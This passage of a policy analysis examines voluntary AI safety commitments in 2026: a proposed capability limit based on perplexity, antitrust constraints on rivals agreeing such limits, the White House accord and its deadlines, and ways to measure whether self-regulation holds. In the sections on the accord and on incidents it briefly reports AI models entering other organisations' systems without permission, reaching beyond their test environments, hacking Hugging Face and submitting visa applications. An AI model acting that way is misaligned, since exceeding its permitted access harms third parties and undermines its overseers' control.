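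OpenAI has proposed shared limits on AI ability that companies could raise as safety techniques improved and people became more capable, according to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026). Before each increase, a company would have to show that its safeguards worked. Existing frameworks focus on dangerous abilities, such as helping to build a weapon. The proposal would also limit general ability, which would go further than any leading developer's current policy.

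Pachocki suggested measuring ability partly by perplexity, which Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) describes as a gauge of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. To calculate it, researchers give the model a text and record the probability it assigned to each word that actually came next:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

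Suppose a model gave the two words of a text probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125. Their product is 1/16, and the perplexity is the square root of the inverse, 16, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Better models score lower, so a limit on ability would be a minimum perplexity. For example, companies might agree not to train any model that scored below 3 on a particular set of texts.

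However, perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, can make it much better at programming or hacking without improving its predictions of ordinary text. A company that had reached the limit could keep making its model more powerful this way.

The choice of measure also has commercial consequences, because a limit on one kind of training would hold back some companies more than others, depending on how much they rely on it. Barge operators and container designers had a similar conflict over Europe's common freight container.

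By early December the companies had not agreed on what to measure, where to set the limit or who would check the results. The proposal does not depend on state law, so preemption would not legally affect it. But preemption would rule out one way to enforce it, which is a state law requiring every developer to respect such a limit.

### What rivals may lawfully agree

Competitors that agree to hold back their products take a legal risk. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat plain agreements among rivals to fix prices or limit output as illegal without much inquiry. A promise by competitors not to build anything above a certain quality could resemble an output limit, although a court might weigh its benefits if it were part of a wider safety standard.

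Safety is a weaker antitrust defence than it sounds. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society had banned competitive bidding among its members, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court held that the society could not justify an agreement not to compete by arguing that competition itself was harmful.

A common standard can also hold safety down. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million for illegally agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required, even though they had the technology. Daimler avoided a fine because it had revealed the scheme. AI developers could similarly agree on a modest test and tacitly promise one another not to go further.

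Officials can use competition law against a voluntary standard they dislike. In July 2019 Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW agreed with California to cut car emissions by more than the federal government planned to require. The Justice Department soon opened a competition investigation, and that September the administration revoked California's authority to set its own limits. The department dropped the investigation in February 2020 without bringing charges. The carmakers made their promise while preemption was in dispute, much as AI developers are doing now.

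Narrower cooperation carries less risk under competition law, since companies that share a testing method can still compete on everything else. A 2015 statute lets them exchange information about cyber threats without liability under that law, and Roll Call reports that the June 2026 draft would have extended the statute through fiscal 2035.

Rivals may also lobby together for a law, so OpenAI and Anthropic could ask Congress to limit AI capability with much less legal risk than if they agreed on a limit privately. Encouragement from officials does not make a private agreement lawful, and the Supreme Court rejected that defence from oil companies in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940). A state can shield an agreement among companies from antitrust law if it clearly authorises and actively supervises it, but a federal bar on state rules for model development would probably prevent states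 from doing this.

### The White House accord

President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Microsoft and Amazon, both founding or early members of the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign. The accord's name comes from an order issued the same day that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in official use, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026).

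The accord is one page long, plus a page for signatures. It calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy frontier models (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Companies should monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, with attention to cyberattacks and to biological and chemical threats. An internal team should check that these controls work and that staff fix any problems. An independent outside auditor should also assess the controls. An independent committee of the board should oversee the work and receive the auditors' reports.

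The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, and to ensure that their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. Mascellino reports that Anthropic had already disclosed four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta and OpenAI had reported incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

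The most careful companies were already doing most of what is in the accord. OpenAI's board had had an independent safety committee since 2024, and METR was already reviewing Anthropic's risk reports. The accord is also weaker than the Seoul promises of 2024 in one respect, because none of its four layers sets a danger level at which a company must stop. The accord's auditors report to the company's own directors, so the public may learn less from them than it has from METR.

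The accord may raise standards more at the other companies. Nvidia is mainly a chip supplier, and xAI had disclosed little about its safety work until 2025, so an outside auditor and a board committee could be a real addition at both.

### Deadlines without penalties

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but neither the companies nor the White House announced a way to enforce it, Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse of AI. Duball notes that Trump did not mention the FTC, the agency best placed to punish a company for breaking a public promise.

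The administration set up a body to follow through on the accord. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reported that the director of national intelligence would lead it and that Vice President JD Vance would be a member. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported that the companies accepted dates for their promises at a meeting in early December. SpaceX now appears on the list in place of xAI, which it owns.

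| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check whether the company is keeping its promises |

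The dates make the promises easier to check, because outsiders can ask whether a company has an auditor on January 1, but they do not settle what the auditor will do. Stan points out that the audits have no required end date. Companies must also hire their auditors a month before they have to finish the standards for the controls. If each company writes its own standards, six auditors could approve six different levels of safety, and a weak standard would be the easiest to pass. The regular meetings could produce a common standard, but the companies have set no date for one.

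The accord names no penalty, but a company might still keep its promise to the White House because the administration can put pressure on signatories in other ways. In June it had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. That pressure depends on the president staying interested. The accord would survive preemption because it does not rest on state law, but it would not replace the published frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protection that SB 53 requires. A company could satisfy all four layers without telling the public what its auditors and directors found.

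### A substitute for law or a draft of one

On one reading, the companies signed the accord instead of accepting regulation. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as making self-regulation Washington's formal response to a series of alarming safety failures. David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Duball calls the accord a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump still opposed. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center objected that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the risks.

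Companies might prefer this arrangement because, in the experiments on voluntary environmental promises, a modest promise by a whole industry greatly reduced support for a strict law. The accord was modest and covered most of the leading developers, although the absence of Microsoft and Amazon made it less representative of the industry.

The accord has not reduced pressure from Congress so far. In the ten weeks after the signing, the leading bills became tougher on developers and stopped overriding stricter state laws. The elections probably explain much of that change, so the accord may still have softened demands that would otherwise have been stronger. The companies accepted deadlines only after the elections had made a law more likely. That timing fits the theory that the threat of regulation drives voluntary practice, but the administration had also spent the autumn setting up its task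 force and might have asked for deadlines anyway.

On the other reading, the accord is a first draft of a law. The signatories agreed that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into laws or regulations, and committed to the measures in the meantime. Dario Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg both called the accord "a start". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving it legal force. Trump's opposition to new AI laws makes that doubtful before 2029, but a later president or Congress could use the same text.

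Financial auditing suggests that legislators would have to add rules on auditors' independence and a way to inspect their work. Large American companies already had outside auditors and board committees when the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, but Enron's auditor had also earned large fees from it for consulting. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 kept those layers but barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, made independent directors responsible for hiring auditors, and created a body to inspect them.

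## Which signals would show whether practice is holding, weakening or converging?

Outsiders can check whether each company that signed the White House accord has hired an auditor by December 31, 2026. They will find it much harder to tell whether the company then handles dangerous models more carefully, because most of that work happens in private. Researchers therefore depend on public evidence such as documents, dates, budgets and complaints. The table shows how seven signals would look if practice froze, weakened, improved without a legal requirement (foster) or became standard across companies.

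| Signal | Where to look | Freeze | Weaken | Foster | Standardize | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of safety frameworks | Successive published versions | Same promises for stronger models | "Will" becomes "may", or exceptions appear | New dangers covered, firmer promises | Same thresholds or exceptions at several companies | A company can keep a promise on paper and ignore it |
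| Safety reports on new models | Release dates and report dates | Same share, delay and tests | Fewer or later reports | Earlier reports on more tests | Same contents and timing everywhere | The company decides which models need a report |
| Outside testers' access | Reports by testers and companies | Same access to stronger models | Fewer days, or no right to publish | More days, including with unreleased models | Same terms for every tester | Many days with a restricted model may reveal little |
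| Incidents reported without a duty | Company statements, press reports, leaks | Same kinds of incident | Journalists reveal them first | Companies report near misses too | Shared format and deadline | More reports can mean more accidents or more honesty |
| Industry bodies | Member lists, tax filings, published penalties | Same rules and budget | Members leave, budget shrinks | Inspections and penalties begin | Members follow one rulebook | A body can attract members by asking little of them |
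| Audit findings | Published reports and their redactions | Same summary every year | Companies withhold findings | Critical findings appear in full | Auditors use the same criteria | Passing a weak standard looks like success |
| Lobbying | Filings, testimony, draft bills | Same positions | A company opposes a duty to do what it already does | A company backs a law stricter than its own practice | Companies take joint positions | Public support can hide private objections |

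Tracking each practice separately reveals more than giving each company a single score, because a company can show several outcomes at once. Anthropic, for example, dropped its promise to pause and added Risk Reports in the same version of its policy.

### How to count

Gellman and Dixon point out that measuring the reach of a voluntary scheme requires knowing how many companies take part and how many should. In online advertising, nobody knew how many should. Frontier AI has few companies, so the harder question is which models to count. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it did not consider it a frontier model. A researcher can deal with cases like this by counting every major release and listing the disputed ones separately, but that count would still miss models that are never released outside the company.

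The average delay in publishing safety reports can also mislead, because it leaves out reports that never appear. Suppose a company releases four models and publishes their safety reports after 0, 0, 10 and 30 days, an average of 10. If it had never published the last report, the average would fall to about 3 days, even though the company had published less. The share of all releases with a report within 30 days avoids this problem because it counts releases without a report.

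Counting promises can mislead in the same way. Suppose a company replaces a framework containing 30 unconditional and 10 conditional commitments with one containing 20 unconditional and 30 conditional ones. The company can truthfully say it has expanded its framework, because the total has grown by a quarter, but the unconditional commitments have fallen by a third. Two readers should classify the sentences independently, because people will disagree about what "we expect to" commits a company to.

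What outside testers can do matters more than how many days they get. A tester who has one month with the model's safeguards switched off, and may publish the results, can learn more than one who has three months with the version that customers use. METR got more access for its November reviews of Anthropic but less freedom to publish, so researchers should record access and freedom to publish separately.

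### Incidents that no law covers

In 2026 OpenAI models hacked into Hugging Face, an AI startup, although nobody had intended it. California's SB 53 did not cover the hack, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Any disclosure about such a case was therefore voluntary under that law. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that California still has to make sure companies report enough about serious incidents. The state also has to decide which companies the law covers and how detailed their frameworks must be. Those decisions could change the figures even if companies behaved the same way.

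Since October 2026, it has been harder to tell which reports are voluntary. After a State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model in testing had submitted visa applications, the administration's AI task force told companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's leaders warned they would not tolerate "delayed notification". They plan a system for companies to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards). But they discussed no new laws or rules at their first official meeting.

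A company that now reports an incident to Washington is acting under pressure, though perhaps not under a legal duty. The public may also hear less, so a fall in public disclosures in 2027 could mean that companies have become more secretive or that they are telling officials instead.

Disclosure can also invite regulation. Members of Congress from both parties cited the Hugging Face hack when they introduced a bill to let the Department of Homeland Security shut down dangerous AI systems, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. A company that hopes to avoid regulation therefore has a reason to say less about its next accident. If companies do more when they fear a law, we should expect more safety documents but not necessarily more admissions of failure. A useful measure is who first told the public about an incident and how many days after it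 happened.

### Members, audits and lobbying

Membership figures alone are weak evidence of compliance. From 2000, American companies could certify themselves under the US–EU Safe Harbor Framework, which eased the transfer of personal data from Europe. Gellman and Dixon cite three studies, the last from 2008, which found that many and perhaps most of the companies claiming to participate did not meet the requirements. The number out of compliance seemed to be growing. In 2010 the Commerce Department, which ran the scheme, still called it successful, while German regulators told companies exporting data to check their American partners themselves.

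A common format can spread without being used accurately. A review of more than 5,000 websites found that use of P3P, a format that let browsers read sites' privacy policies, grew between 2003 and 2006. But a 2010 study found errors in the P3P policies of 11,176 of more than 33,000 sites, about a third. If AI developers adopt a common template for safety reports, researchers will still have to compare the reports with what independent testers find.

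Companies can also cooperate more than their industry bodies' written rules suggest. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) described an antitrust suit accusing the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development. Whatever its merits, the suit gives rivals a reason to put less in writing, so a lack of written rules might reflect legal caution rather than a lack of interest in common standards.

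In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asked who audits the auditors under the White House accord, a question that applies to audits in general. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so she would gain from stricter rules about who may do the work, but the question is still a good one. Outsiders can ask which body accredits each auditor, what else the auditor sells to the company, and who sees an unfavourable finding.

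A lack of penalties is weak evidence that companies obey the law, because violations may go undetected. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and that enforcement will probably depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

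Lobbying is the hardest signal to read, because federal lobbying reports list the bills a company worked on and how much it spent, but not which side it took. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each called President Trump's order on reviewing new models an important step. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the signed order asked for about a month of government access before release, instead of the 90 days in an earlier draft. PPC Land cites a consultant's account that Trump put off signing the earlier draft after objections from industry, including from David Sacks.

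Sacks did not speak for the three developers, so his objection is not evidence of what they asked for in private. But a researcher who counted only public statements would record three companies in favour of federal review and miss that the review period had shrunk by two-thirds. The researcher would learn more by comparing drafts with final texts and finding out who objected in between.

### Two checklists, applied to the White House accord

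Gellman and Dixon list eight traits that the privacy programmes of 1997–2007 tended to share. The programmes had offices in Washington, close to potential regulators. They wrote their rules in secret, had few or no outsiders on their boards, and covered only part of their industry. They promoted themselves loudly, lacked the power to enforce their rules or keep their members, and were short of money. Most faded within a few years, once the pressure eased.

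In 2000 the National Consumer Council, a British consumer body, published a checklist of fifteen requirements for a credible self-regulatory scheme. Under the checklist, a scheme needs public confidence, publicity and funding that does not compromise its aims. Outsiders should help design it, and independent members should hold up to three-quarters of the seats on its governing body, or more. The industry's own institutions should control it as little as is practical. Its code should state clear principles, measurable standards and intended outcomes, and be regularly reviewed. The scheme should monitor compliance, handle complaints, resolve disputes independently and impose commercially significant penalties. It should also publish performance indicators and account to the public, for instance in an annual report.

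Some items fit AI badly. Complaints procedures matter for a shop's customers, but a person harmed by an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have dealt with the developer. Having an office in Washington reveals little about an accord signed with the president. The next table applies the most informative items.

| Item | The accord in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Covers most of the industry | Largely: six companies, including the leading developers, but not Microsoft or Amazon |
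| Outsiders help write the rules | Partly: the companies agreed the deadlines with federal officials |
| Independent members govern the scheme | No joint governing body, only committees of each company's own directors |
| Measurable standards | Not yet: companies have until January 31 to set minimum internal standards |
| Penalties that hurt commercially | None announced |
| Regular public account of results | None required |
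| Lasts after political attention fades | Too early to tell |

The accord does best on coverage and worst on penalties and publicity. Federal involvement is less of a safeguard than it seems, because federal officials also ran the Safe Harbor Framework and hardly enforced it. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, proposed similar criteria for schemes it shares with industry, including near-universal participation, credible sanctions and adequate funding. Ofcom's list also included auditing and review by the regulator, a job the accord gives to no regulator.

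Gellman and Dixon also recommend that companies make public, financially backed commitments for a set number of years. Signatories that meant to stay in the accord would lose little by doing this now, so their willingness would help show whether they intend to stay.

The warning signs don't prove failure, because Gellman and Dixon drew them mostly from programmes that had failed and did not check how many successful schemes share them. For example, the nuclear industry's inspection body keeps its plant evaluations confidential and has a strong reputation, but it has a federal regulator behind it. Secrecy is more worrying when nobody with the power to act sees the findings.

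### Comparing what the law requires with what it does not

California's law covers all the large American developers, so researchers cannot compare developers subject to state law with similar ones that are not. They can instead compare practices that the California, New York and Illinois laws require, such as incident reporting, with practices those laws leave voluntary, such as letting outsiders test a model. The figures below are invented.

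| Practices | Share of releases before the law | Share after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required by state law | 70% | 95% | +25 points |
| Not required | 60% | 50% | −10 points |
| Gap between them | 10 points | 45 points | +35 points |

If the two kinds of practice would otherwise have moved together, the 35 points measure how much the law separated them. The result would suggest that the law sustains the practices it requires while companies neglect the rest, and that preemption would put the required practices at risk. It would not show how fast they would decline, and the decline could be slow. The big food brands kept their labels for at least 17 months after Congress overrode Vermont's law.

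Such a result would rest on very few companies. Suppose five developers each release four models before the law and four after it. The fall from 60% to 50% is then a fall from 12 releases to 10, which one developer could cause by changing its mind about two models. The 20 releases in each period are also not independent evidence, because each developer's executives decide on four of them.

Legislators also did not choose the required practices at random. SB 53 largely copied what several companies already did, so those practices might have spread without it. If the required practices had already been rising by 10 points a year and the others falling by 5, the gap would have widened by 15 points anyway, leaving 20 points to attribute to the law. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that lawmakers weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology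 industry. The practices they left out were therefore probably the ones companies found most burdensome, and the most likely to decline with or without a law.

The law may also have caused part of the decline, because a safety team that spends more time on compulsory documents has less time for voluntary tests. In that case the 35 points would include a harm caused by the law, counted as if it were a gain. If the two groups contain the same number of practices, and all matter equally, the average share rises only from 65% to 72.5%.

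Europe's code of practice complicates the sorting because it requires outside evaluation of the riskiest models in most cases. A practice that is voluntary in California may be nearly compulsory for a model also sold in France. Researchers would need a third group for practices that only European rules require, which would leave even fewer practices in each group.

### Dates that will test the explanations

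Companies' voluntary safety practice may depend mainly on the threat of law, on customers, staff and courts, or on the cost of safeguards and the pace of rivals. These explanations imply different predictions, and several events in 2027 could help distinguish between them, though only some have set dates.

| Event | If the threat of law matters most | If customers, staff and courts matter most | If cost and rivalry matter most |
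|---|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026: auditors, safety teams and plans due | All six companies comply | All six comply, and some publish what the audit covers | All six comply, with narrow audits |
| January 31, 2027: minimum standards and board reviews due | Standards just strict enough to weaken the case for a law | Stricter standards at companies whose buyers ask questions | Standards that require no signatory to change much |
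| About February 12, 2027: the task force's 120 days end, with no new rules | Less disclosure, unless Congress looks likely to act | Little change | Little change |
| No date: Congress preempts state law without an equivalent rule | Companies drop practices that no remaining law requires | Practices that buyers can see survive | Loosening continues at the old pace |
| No date: a court strikes down SB 53 | Shorter frameworks and later reports | Little change | Cheap documents stay, costly safeguards depend on rivals |
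| No date: a court upholds SB 53 | Fewer cuts, since more states may copy the law | Little change | Required documents stay, other safeguards keep loosening |

Researchers will learn little if the companies meet the December deadline, because all three explanations predict that they will. They would learn more if the companies missed it, since the companies accepted the dates only weeks earlier and hiring an auditor is cheap for them. The January standards are a better test, provided the companies publish them. Stan notes that the companies have agreed only to aim for a board committee meeting by then, so delaying that meeting would not break a promise.

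Enactment of preemption would be the strongest test, but after the midterm elections it is also the least likely event on the list. Its usefulness as a test would depend on the law's wording. The June 2026 draft bill, for example, would have made disclosure of catastrophic risks a federal duty, so continued disclosure would not have been voluntary. Practices that lost their state rule and got no federal one, such as marking AI-generated images, would be more informative. A three-year limit like the draft's would add another test, because companies that respond to the threat of law should improve their practices again as the return of state regulation approaches.

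Any collapse in voluntary practice is unlikely to be immediate. The Network Advertising Initiative took about two years to shrink from nine companies to two, so a survey one month after preemption might find no change even if the threat of law had mattered a great deal. Researchers also need to save companies' current frameworks and reports now for comparison, because companies can replace web pages without notice.

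No court has ruled on SB 53. The closest case is xAI's challenge to California's law on training-data summaries. A district court refused to block that law, and California has asked the Ninth Circuit to affirm, arguing that the law serves "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. A win for xAI would encourage challenges to SB 53, which also works mainly through disclosure. Companies that respond to the threat of law might then start trimming their published frameworks before any court ruled on SB 53. If a court struck down SB 53, similar laws in New York and Illinois could still keep the frameworks in place, unless the court's reasoning also undermined those laws. An unchanged framework would therefore not prove that a company had its own reasons for keeping it.
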